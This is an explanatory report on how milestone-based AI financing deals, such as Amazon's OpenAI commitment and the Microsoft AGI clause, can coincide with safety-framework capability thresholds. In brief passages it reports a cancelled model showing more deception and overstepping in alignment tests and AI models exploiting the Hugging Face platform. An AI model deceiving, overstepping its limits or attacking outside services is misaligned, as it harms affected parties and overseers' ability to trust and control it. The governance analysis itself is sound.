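# When financial contracts and safety policies are keyed to the same capability thresholds

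## Background: safety thresholds and payments that depend on milestones

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability a model should not reach without extra safeguards. Many developers also raise money, or buy and sell companies, under contracts that pay out when someone reaches an agreed milestone. Sometimes the milestone and the safety threshold are based on the same ability.

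Suppose a hypothetical developer is building a model for software security work. An investor has agreed to buy $600 million of the developer's shares once the model can audit a large program, find a serious flaw and write code that exploits it, all without human help. Customers would pay well for this ability, but attackers would want it too. The developer's safety framework therefore commits it to keeping any such model under stronger security and not selling it until safeguards against misuse are ready. Passing a test for this ability would bring the developer $600 million and require it to start costly precautions, while failing would postpone both.

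### The if-then structure of a safety framework

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that requires a response once an AI model reaches it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes many of the actions in safety frameworks as if-then commitments. For instance, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. A November 2025 update in the same series counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

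Developers wrote the first frameworks as voluntary commitments, and lawmakers have since built on them. The research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, gives California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document explaining how its practices align with the Californian and European rules. A developer that departs from its framework to collect a payment may therefore have to answer to a regulator as well as its own board.

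The developer first names a dangerous capability. Safety staff, usually with outside specialists, then work out how someone could use a model to cause severe harm and which abilities would make that possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this work threat modelling in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Senior management then adopts the resulting thresholds as company policy.

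Testing comes next, and most developers assign it to a team separate from the one that built the model. The testers may start with a quick comparison. If the new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer already judged safe to release, they can usually stop there, and automated benchmarks can show this within days. Otherwise they check whether the model removes a particular bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. That takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the findings are worrying. The most realistic and most expensive method is to simulate a large part of an attack, give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources, and measure the difference. Whatever the method, testers have to draw out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time, which is called elicitation. If they do this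 half-heartedly, the model will look weaker than it is.

Senior people usually then judge whether the results meet the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that preceded a substantial rewrite in February 2026. Under that version, the testers' report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made "the ultimate determination". The results may not settle whether a model has reached the threshold. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each concluded that they could not rule out a dangerous level of help with biological weapons, and each applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

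Once the developer has decided to act, its security engineers protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, while product teams build filters, access limits and monitoring. At OpenAI, an internal committee of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels. A model at the lower level can't be released until its safeguards are adequate, and a model at the upper level also needs safeguards during development. By November 2026, the company was sorting its measures by stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which lists closed test environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for use inside the company, and protection against misuse and misalignment for outside release.

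The decision on release comes last. The Frontier Model Forum describes a designated decision-maker, often separate from the testers, who has the authority to stop a deployment or a training run and is formally responsible for the remaining risk. In practice this is a chief executive or a small group of executives, overseen by the board. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay.

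The developer normally makes all of these decisions itself. When OpenAI cancelled a planned October release, Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, welcomed the result but objected to a private company being the one to decide. The cancelled model had done badly on alignment tests, showing more deception and overstepping than earlier models. A payment that depends on a release date can therefore be delayed for safety reasons unrelated to a capability threshold.

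OpenAI had gone through the full sequence with an earlier model in the same line. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its highest cybersecurity level. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the company's latest models intended for release, and a hold on its largest planned run of that kind. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. These measures were partly a response to a separate incident, in which OpenAI models exploited the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, so the threshold does not account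 for all of the delay and added computing. On September 1, after more tests, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI had by then acted on an inconclusive result for 25 days, a period for which a contract that paid on a pass would have needed a rule.

### Why developers use capability as a stand-in for risk

Developers want to limit risk, meaning the chance that a model causes serious harm and the size of that harm. They cannot measure risk directly before release because it depends on who gets hold of the model, what they intend, what money and materials they have, and how well their targets defend themselves. Catastrophic harms are also too rare to provide useful statistics. The model's capability is the factor that developers can test in-house, so they use capability levels "as a proxy for risk" (Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*).

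The substitute is rough. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that there is no agreed method for turning even the most realistic simulation into an estimate of real-world risk. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike in aviation or nuclear power. The wording can also be disputed, as Pistillo shows with "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase from OpenAI's first framework that reasonable observers could read differently. Two parties with $600 million at stake will find vagueness harder to accept than a safety team, which can always err towards caution.

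Regulators have used an even less direct measure of risk, the amount of computation that goes into training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and that a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Computation is easy to count, but models trained with the same amount can differ widely in capability.

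Capability is also what customers pay for. Bengio and colleagues use coding as the example in their 2025 update, because strong coding ability is highly valuable for legitimate work and could also be used for cyberattacks. Investors may well measure progress by the same ability that a safety team treats as a warning sign.

### Payments that depend on milestones

A payment trigger is the event that releases money, shares or rights under a contract. The table lists five common forms of conditional payment, with invented figures.

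| Form | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tranche | One instalment of an investment, often due only if the company meets a condition | An investor agrees to buy 4 million shares now for $400 million and 6 million more for $600 million when a model passes a test. If no model passes, the developer has $400 million and the investor has 4 million shares. |
| Warrant | A right to buy shares at a fixed price, which may become usable only after a milestone | A warrant covers 1 million shares at $50 each. If the milestone arrives and the shares are worth $80, the holder pays $50 million for $80 million of shares; otherwise the warrant expires. |
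| Earnout | Part of the price of an acquired company, which the buyer pays later if the company reaches agreed milestones | A buyer pays $300 million at closing and owes $100 million more if the acquired team's model passes a test within two years. A pass in month 23 makes the price $400 million; a pass in month 25 leaves it at $300 million. |
| Contingent value right | A security for the shareholders of an acquired company that pays if stated events happen by stated dates | Holders of 50 million shares each get $20 a share in cash, plus $3 a share if a drug wins approval by the end of 2028. Approval in time costs the buyer $150 million more; approval a day late costs it nothing more. |
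| Milestone payment | A fixed sum under a licence or development contract, due at an agreed stage of the work | A drug company pays a laboratory $20 million on signing, $50 million when final-stage trials begin and $200 million on approval. If the drug fails in those trials, the laboratory keeps $70 million. |

Some AI investments paid in tranches are already very large. In February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced that Amazon would invest $15 billion at the start and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". Amazon has since paid the full $50 billion, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026).

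The most obvious reason to pay in stages is that nobody knows in advance whether a research programme will work. An investor who pays this way learns more about its chances before paying the rest. In the tranche example, the investor risks $400 million rather than $1 billion while the model is unproven.

Conditional payments also let people who disagree about value reach a deal. Suppose the founders of a small AI company put its chance of reaching a milestone at 80% and will not sell for less than $400 million. The buyer puts the chance at 30% and will not pay more than $250 million, so no fixed price suits both. The buyer then offers $100 million now and $400 million if the company reaches the milestone. The founders value this offer at 100 + 0.8 × 400 = $420 million, and the buyer expects it to cost 100 + 0.3 × 400 = $220 million, so both can accept. (The arithmetic ignores the wait for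 the money and any dislike of risk.) Parties who disagree more widely will tend to make more of the price conditional on the milestone, so more money will depend on the judgement of whoever decides whether it has been reached.

Milestone payments also give investors control over later funding. A developer that misses a condition has to ask the investor for the next payment, and the investor can insist on changes, waive the condition or stop funding the developer. Managers who know this have a reason to steer their work towards whatever the contract measures.

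### What a payment is worth to the developer

The face value of a tranche is the amount the investor pays, which is usually far more than the developer gains. In the example, the investor pays $600 million for 6 million shares. If those shares are worth $100 each, the exchange is even. The developer gains by getting capital that is cheaper or more certain than it could find elsewhere. Suppose other investors would pay only $90 a share at that moment. The developer would have to issue about 6.67 million shares to raise $600 million from them, so the tranche saves it about 0.67 million shares. At $90 each, those shares are worth about $60 million, a tenth of the face value.

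The gain can even be negative. Passing the test is good news, and if it lifts the share price to $130, the developer must sell for $600 million shares that others would buy for $780 million. Such fixed prices exist. Terms that Amazon disclosed in a securities filing would have let it buy OpenAI's shares at the price of the earlier funding round even after a stock-market listing. But for a developer that is about to run out of cash, the tranche may decide whether the company survives, and would be worth far more than $60 million.

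An earnout differs because it pays for something already sold. The founders in the example have handed over their company and give up nothing further for the last $100 million, so they gain the full amount, ignoring tax and the delay. A $100 million earnout can therefore influence a decision more than a $600 million tranche, and a reviewer who ranks contracts by their headline figures may get the order wrong. Contingent value rights are similar, as are most milestone payments under a licence, although some of the licence money pays for future work. The holder of the warrant in the table gains $30 million, the difference between the value of the shares and their fixed price.

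It also matters who receives the payment. Founders with an earnout often still run the team whose model is being tested. Holders of a contingent value right are typically scattered former shareholders who depend on the buyer to reach the milestone, and the buyer saves money if it reaches the milestone late.

### Shared thresholds and proxy triggers

A shared threshold is a capability level that both triggers a payment under a contract and requires extra caution under a safety framework. The invented developer's security audit is an example. The contract and the framework can word the threshold differently, as long as the same level of ability triggers both the payment and the extra caution.

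Many contracts instead use a proxy trigger, which ties payment to a measure such as revenue or installed computing power that tends to rise with capability but does not measure it directly. A developer can reach a revenue target by selling an older model more widely, without any new capability. It can also cross a capability threshold with an in-house model that earns nothing. Safety decisions still affect proxy triggers. Delaying a release by three months means three months without sales of that product, and if the contract has a deadline, those months may decide whether the payment ever falls due. This creates pressure over the release date rather than the capability test, so a better test would not relieve it.

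Anyone who drafts, approves or reviews such a contract or framework needs to ask whether the payment trigger overlaps with a capability threshold. If it does, they also need to ask whom the overlap rewards and for what, and what the parties can do about it through the choice of measure, the terms of the contract and the safety framework.

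## What actually triggers payment in the large AI contracts

AI developers rarely publish their financing contracts. Outsiders know the terms mainly from company announcements, press reports and filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires listed companies to disclose important agreements. OpenAI is not listed, so most documents about its funding have come from its investors. Amazon published a contract with OpenAI in February 2026, and Anthropic published several of its contracts in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares. Amazon and Anthropic both blacked out figures and definitions that determine when the money is due.

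### Microsoft, OpenAI and the general-intelligence clause

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of work. For almost seven years it was a term in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would cover its computing costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft would have no commercial rights to AGI itself. In early 2026 Microsoft still had exclusive access to OpenAI's intellectual property, such as model weights, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through OpenAI's public statements, from the 2019 announcement to its apparent end.

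The clause was the reverse of a tranche, because Microsoft would have lost rights when OpenAI reached AGI, just when those rights would have been worth most.

OpenAI was giving Microsoft a share of its revenue, and under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, it would keep doing so until AGI. If, for illustration, OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and Microsoft's share was 20%, reaching AGI would save OpenAI $10 billion a year at Microsoft's expense. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to say it had reached AGI, and Microsoft had an equally large one to deny it.

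The two companies needed a definition of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not specify which work counts, how to compare a system with people, or how many tasks make up "most", so a court would struggle to apply the definition without further guidance.

The 2023 version of the contract apparently used a financial test instead. In December 2024 The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had given investors, that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, which were about $100 billion by Willison's account. A dollar figure is easier to argue about than "most economically valuable work", but it measures profit rather than capability, so a clause that everyone described as a capability trigger was close to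 being a proxy trigger. A very able model that OpenAI gave away or sold in a price war might never qualify. And because the test was whether the systems could generate the profit, someone would have had to forecast it.

Under the structure OpenAI described, its nonprofit board would determine when the company had reached AGI, so one party to the deal would make the decision. The October 2025 agreement still let OpenAI declare AGI but required an independent expert panel to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. On February 27, 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed, but they did not include the definition.

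Two months later the clause seems to have disappeared. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI. The announcement does not mention AGI or what happened to Microsoft's separate rights to research methods. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause has ended, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. The inference is strong for the revenue share, which now ends in 2030 or when payments reach the cap, regardless of what OpenAI builds.

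OpenAI gave "greater predictability" as a benefit of the new terms. The companies had already tried to define AGI with a phrase from a charter, reportedly a profit figure, and a panel of experts before they agreed on fixed dates and a cap. Neither has said that AGI proved impossible to define for this purpose, but both were well advised and had billions of dollars at stake when they chose to stop making the terms depend on it. People planning a similar clause have reason to ask why.

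### The terms of Amazon's $35 billion commitment

The first instalment of Amazon's investment in OpenAI was $15 billion, due on March 31, 2026, with no capability milestone attached. The contract for the remaining $35 billion, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), covers 50,895,254 shares at about $687.69 each, the same price as the first instalment. Amazon could buy any number of these shares at any time until OpenAI listed its stock, so it held an option at a fixed price as well as a duty to pay.

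Two events would turn the option into an obligation to buy every remaining share. One was a stock-market listing. OpenAI would first file a confidential draft of its registration statement (Form S-1), then notify Amazon at least six weeks before the expected listing. Payment would be due four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI made the S-1 public, whichever was later. For example, if OpenAI had given notice on September 1 and published its S-1 on October 1, Amazon would have had to pay by October 8.

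Amazon's summary for its shareholders differs from the contract. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes the trigger as OpenAI "consummating" a listing, which suggests that the money comes after the listing, when under the contract it would normally come before. A reviewer who relied on the summary would have misjudged when OpenAI could expect the money and whether it could count on having it during the listing.

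The contract calls the other event a "Mandatory Funding Event", and Amazon blacked out the whole definition but left the timetable legible. OpenAI had two business days to notify Amazon that the event had occurred, and Amazon had to pay five business days after receiving the notice. An undisclosed milestone could therefore have triggered a $35 billion payment in about seven business days. If OpenAI gave notice late, Amazon's deadline was extended by the same number of days. OpenAI needed 25 days in August 2026 to determine whether its Astra model had reached a cybersecurity threshold, so if the milestone involved a comparable test, the timing of the payment would have depended heavily on when the event counted as having occurred.

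OpenAI would have made the initial claim that it had met the milestone. The unredacted text gives no outsider a role in confirming that claim, although the redacted definition may. A dispute would have gone to the Delaware Chancery Court, where either company could have asked a judge to order the other to complete the sale. The unredacted text also contains no efforts clause, which would have required OpenAI to work towards the milestone with a stated degree of diligence.

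Payment would have required more than reaching the milestone. Regulators had to approve the purchase, OpenAI could not be insolvent or have agreed to sell itself, and its chief executive or chief financial officer had to certify that it had kept its promises to Amazon. Amazon also blacked out two conditions about the companies' commercial agreements and another about a "Specified Event". OpenAI had to tell Amazon within two business days after its senior management learned of such an event, and again when the event ended, so the term covers something that can block payment temporarily. A lawsuit, a government order or a long safety pause would fit that description.

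The whole commitment would expire on December 31, 2028, if Amazon had not paid by then, or sooner if the companies' joint collaboration agreement ended. That agreement is not public, as the technology site GeekWire points out, so nobody outside the companies knows what could have ended it.

### Whether the hidden milestone was general intelligence

The idea that Amazon's money depended on AGI comes from the press. In February 2026, The Information cited three people involved who had communicated with OpenAI executives in reporting that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. The companies were still negotiating at the time and could have changed the milestone before they signed. Later reports made the same claim about the signed contract. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites the Financial Times as saying the milestone was AGI, and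 adds that the term "seems ripe for interpretation".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to contradict this on the day the companies announced the deal. "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," he told CNBC. GeekWire took the remark as a sign that Amazon's contract had no AGI clause. But the remark describes the Microsoft clause, under which AGI would have ended an investor's rights. A contract that requires an investor to pay when AGI is reached does not "stop" at AGI, so Altman's statement could be true whether or not the Mandatory Funding Event involved AGI.

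Some kind of AGI milestone is plausible, but the available evidence does not establish one. Even if the reports are right, they do not say how the contract defined the milestone. If the definition was based on profit, like the one reported for Microsoft in 2023, the milestone would have been another proxy trigger, but a definition based on test results could have created a threshold shared with safety policies.

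### Why Amazon paid early

Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by July 31, 2026, more than two years before its commitment would have expired. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* sets out the instalments given in the quarterly report that Amazon filed that day. After the first $15 billion, Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30. Amazon did not explain why it had paid.

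The Financial Times reported the next day that OpenAI had met neither condition. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* (Zhang 张) summarises that report in Chinese and describes the two conditions as a listing and a major technical breakthrough. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced on June 8, before the last payment, that it had confidentially filed an S-1. Some readers might take this filing to be the listing trigger, which would contradict the Financial Times report.

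Under the contract, a confidential filing allowed OpenAI to send Amazon a listing notice, but no payment was due until five business days after OpenAI publicly filed an S-1. When Amazon made its last payment, OpenAI had not gone public or announced a date for doing so. The Financial Times expected it to start the listing process in 2027, according to 新浪网's *消息称亚马逊已完成对OpenAI的500亿美元注资* (2026). The June filing is therefore consistent with the report that OpenAI had not met the listing condition.

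In the second quarter, Amazon bought only $13.7 billion of the $35 billion in shares, which is evidence that the hidden milestone did not trigger the purchase. Either trigger would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares, whereas the contract let it buy only some if it chose to invest. A voluntary purchase is therefore the simplest explanation, though others are possible. The contract would have split a required purchase if the law had let Amazon buy only some of the shares at first, and the companies could have agreed to change the terms. A few words are also missing from the milestone provision.

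The last $21.3 billion is harder to classify because it was the whole remaining balance, which a milestone in July would also have released. The only evidence against a milestone payment is the Financial Times report, which relied in part on unnamed people who knew about the deal. That is reasonable evidence, and it fits the earlier instalment, so Amazon most likely chose to make both payments. The completed investment should not be taken as a sign that OpenAI had privately declared AGI.

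Amazon's motive seems to have been commercial. According to the people the newspaper quoted, it agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April. Microsoft had previously held near-exclusive control over OpenAI's cloud computing and had considered legal action over the Amazon deal. The new terms allowed Amazon's cloud business to serve OpenAI freely. Amazon had a lot to gain, because OpenAI had agreed to buy another $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over eight years.

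Amazon would have owed nothing more if 2028 ended without a listing or a milestone. It gave up that protection by paying early, evidently because it valued the relationship more. OpenAI's $35 billion stopped depending on a milestone because Amazon chose not to wait for one. An investor can do the same with any tranche, and a developer under pressure to pass a test can always ask for early payment. Amazon's commitment ended once it had paid in full, so the hidden milestone can no longer release any money.

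### Revenue and computing capacity at Anthropic

Anthropic applied to list its shares on October 26, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has 33 exhibits, including financing agreements with Google, Amazon and the chip company Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the agreements' terms. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to targets for Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and the units of capacity.

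Amazon had committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic by the end of July 2026 and had paid $18 billion of it, according to Zhang (张), so up to $15 billion remained unpaid.

Both triggers are proxies for capability, but computing capacity comes before it and revenue comes after. A developer installs chips, uses some of them to train a model, and may then find that the model has a new ability. The developer earns revenue from the model only after testing and releasing it to paying customers. A long safety delay before release might therefore put a Google target out of reach. The delay need not stop anyone from installing chips, so Anthropic could meet Amazon's capacity trigger before releasing the model.

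They also differ in who controls the outcome. Revenue depends on Anthropic and its customers, and auditors can check the figure. Amazon supplies Anthropic with cloud computing and with chips of its own design. If the capacity that counts is Amazon's, then Amazon has some influence over whether the money it owes falls due. We would need the missing definitions to know how much.

Broadcom's $42 billion agreement, the largest financing document in the set, has no performance milestone of this kind. Anthropic leases equipment through Broadcom and owes rent every quarter, which it can pay in notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. This kind of financing grows with the number of chips Anthropic leases. It pays for equipment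 used to build more capable models, and no one has to test a model for it to continue.

### Warrants and executive share awards

OpenAI can also gain from a contract in which it is the customer. In October 2025 it agreed to buy enough of AMD's AI chips to draw six gigawatts of power. In return, AMD gave it a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The warrant becomes usable in stages, first when OpenAI deploys the first gigawatt and then as its purchases grow. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price the full warrant would be worth about $96 billion.

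AMD's announcement also included a condition that OpenAI achieve certain technical and commercial milestones, which AMD described as those needed to deploy its chips at scale. These seem to concern whether the hardware and software work in OpenAI's data centres rather than what OpenAI's models can do. But "technical" could cover either, so a reviewer should still read such a milestone in full.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, holds a different kind of warrant. It dates from the company's reorganisation in October 2025 and gives the foundation additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. No model test or release date affects it directly, and a single delayed product would hardly matter over 15 years. However, the foundation would gain from a very large rise in the company's value, and its directors are responsible for overseeing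 the company's safety decisions.

Companies sometimes set technical milestones for their executives as well. Tesla's shareholders approved an award for Elon Musk in November 2025 that could give him about 424 million shares in 12 stages. Each stage requires Tesla to reach a market value, starting at $2 trillion and ending at $8.5 trillion, and to meet an operating target. Some of these targets are for profit, and others are for products, such as one million robots delivered, one million robotaxis in commercial operation and ten million active subscriptions to its driving software. A car has to drive itself to count as a robotaxi, so that target requires some capability, but even a far more capable driving system would not meet it until Tesla had enough cars in service.

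### How many contracts pay directly on capability

The table compares the main contracts and awards that release money, shares or rights when a trigger is met. It leaves out Broadcom's notes, which cover rent as it falls due.

| Contract or award | What is at stake | Trigger | Who or what settles it | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, AGI clause (2019 to April 2026) | Microsoft's commercial rights and, later, its share of OpenAI's revenue | AGI, reportedly defined in 2023 as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI; from October 2025 an expert panel had to verify its declaration | The full contractual definition |
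| Amazon and OpenAI (February to July 2026) | $35 billion for shares | An undisclosed milestone or a listing; Amazon could also pay by choice | OpenAI would give notice of the milestone | The milestone, any outside judge, and several conditions on payment |
| Google and Anthropic | $30 billion of funding | Revenue targets | Anthropic's revenue | The targets |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Part of a commitment of up to $33 billion | Computing capacity | An amount of capacity | The units of capacity |
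| AMD and OpenAI | A warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | Chip deployment, AMD's share price, and technical and commercial milestones | Purchases, the stock market and progress in deployment | AMD's announcement gave no details of the technical milestones |
| OpenAI Foundation | A warrant for more OpenAI shares | A rise of more than tenfold in the share price after 15 years | OpenAI's share price | The announcement gave no number of shares |
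| Tesla and Elon Musk | About 424 million Tesla shares | Market value, together with profit or product targets | The stock market and Tesla's operating figures | Tesla published the main targets |

Under their public terms, none of these contracts releases money when a model passes a capability test. The Microsoft clause named a level of ability, but reaching it would have taken rights away from Microsoft, and the only reported numerical definition of that level was an amount of profit. Amazon's contract with OpenAI may have included a true capability trigger. The contracts with Google and AMD, and Amazon's with Anthropic, rely on measures such as revenue and installed chips, which the parties can count without judging how intelligent a model is.

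None of the largest public deals has been confirmed to share a threshold with a safety policy. Pressure through proxy triggers is much better documented. However, the sample is small and tilted towards listed companies and very large sums. A private fund that invests $50 million in a small developer has no duty to publish the deal's milestones, and such a deal might well depend on a technical test, because a young company has little revenue to measure.

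Even the public contracts are redacted, which limits the finding. Anthropic's exhibits cite an SEC rule that lets a company leave out information that it treats as private or confidential and that is not material, meaning roughly that it would not matter to a reasonable investor. Amazon gave the same two reasons for its redactions. Companies make these redactions without asking permission first, though SEC staff can ask to see the full text.

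The condition on a $35 billion payment can count as immaterial because materiality depends on the company that files the document. For Amazon, which filed the contract, $35 billion is a little over 1% of its market value of about $2.8 trillion. The payment mattered far more to OpenAI, which had no duty to file. The rule exists to inform investors, and it doesn't cover whether a hidden term could affect a decision about the safety of a model.

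As a result, nobody outside the two companies and their advisers can tell whether Amazon's milestone matched any threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. Nor can they tell what evidence OpenAI would have needed, whether a model it kept in-house would have counted, or whether a safety pause would have suspended the payment. These questions no longer affect this contract because Amazon paid early, but the same wording could leave the same terms undisclosed in the next one.

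## Checking whether a payment trigger and a safety trigger coincide

Redactions prevent outsiders from comparing a contract against a safety framework, but the parties have the full text of both and can compare them before signing and again whenever either document changes. A reviewer lists the payment triggers and the safety thresholds, then checks every pair to see whether they coincide.

### How to list and sort the triggers

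The first list covers payment triggers. For each one, the reviewer writes down what the contract measures, the deadline and who decides whether the developer has met the condition. One contract may need several entries, as Amazon's did for its listing and its undisclosed milestone. Earnouts, warrants and executive awards belong on the list too, because the people who hold them may take part in a safety decision.

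The second list covers the safety framework. For each capability threshold, the reviewer notes the ability, how the developer tests for it, who decides whether the threshold has been reached, and what the developer must then do. The required response can range from stronger security, which the developer may already have, to a halt in development.

Each payment trigger then goes against each capability threshold, and the reviewer puts the pair into one of four groups.

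| Relationship | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | One test result would settle both | The contract and the framework both use the score on one set of hacking tasks |
| Same ability, measured differently | The tests or judges differ, but a model that passes one will probably pass the other | The investor runs a trial audit of a real program, and the developer uses its own hacking tasks |
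| Proxy trigger that depends on the threshold | The contract measures something else, but the developer can hardly achieve it without a model that crosses the threshold | A revenue target that the developer's current products cannot meet |
| Unrelated | The developer could easily reach either one without the other | A payment for installing chips, and a threshold for help with biological weapons |

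A payment trigger and a safety trigger share a threshold if they rely on the same measure or ability. If the payment trigger is a proxy, the reviewer can ask whether the developer would meet it using only models it has already released. If sales forecasts show that it would, a safety decision about the next model is unlikely to block the payment.

The invented developer's $600 million security-audit milestone, for example, would be a shared threshold under a framework like OpenAI's, even if the contract never mentioned safety. OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical, and a model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. The milestone requires nearly the same ability. Meeting it would not by itself put a model at Critical, which requires much more than one flaw in one program.

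### What the three frameworks require

The next table gives the thresholds of three large developers in shortened form, with wording from OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's policy as rewritten in February 2026 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025. OpenAI's text is the oldest, but OpenAI was still applying its definition of Critical when it rated its Astra model in September 2026.

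| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | **High:** as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024. **Critical:** a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI that fully automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top-tier research teams, for instance by fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | **Acceleration:** AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for instance twice as fast. **Automation:** AI that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost |
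| Cyberattacks | **High:** automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No formal threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
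| Biological weapons | **High:** meaningful help for novices in making known threats. **Critical:** helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Significant help for people with basic technical training; a higher level covers weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm |

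At High, OpenAI requires strong security controls in all three areas. For biology and cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. For cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before it uses the model on a large scale internally. For AI research, the framework lists only the security controls. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

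Google DeepMind recommends roughly security level 2 for biology and cybersecurity, level 3 for accelerated AI research and level 4 for full automation, on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. It also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing a model that has reached a threshold. For AI research, it also does this before large-scale use inside Google. Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards against help with known biological and chemical weapons. For its higher thresholds, it commits mainly to publishing reports that explain the risks and its safeguards.

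What a developer does can differ from what its framework says. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but on August 18, 2026, with some of its work on Astra still paused, it was only promising a revision. It released the model on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In practice, "halt further development" meant several weeks of partial delay. A reviewer who wants to know how much a threshold would hold a developer back should therefore look at what the developer did last time as well as at the framework.

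Even people who know a threshold well can disagree over whether a model has crossed it. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack did not meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI had much more to explain about how that threshold worked. Another view in the same article was that Critical might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. OpenAI had rated its newest model High. An investor and a developer who used the threshold's wording in a contract could have the same argument in court.

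OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group starts with automated tests that have preset warning scores, then makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. It can order deeper studies before it decides. On the reviewer's list, the measure is therefore an expert opinion, and an investor cannot tell for certain from any score whether the developer has crossed the threshold.

### How the thresholds change

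A contract may last for years, but the frameworks have changed every few months. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revision dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported, and split the old model autonomy category into three. Only one of the three, AI self-improvement, kept formal thresholds. A contract signed in 2024 that paid when a model reached "medium" for autonomy would, within about a year, have depended on a rating and a category that no longer existed.

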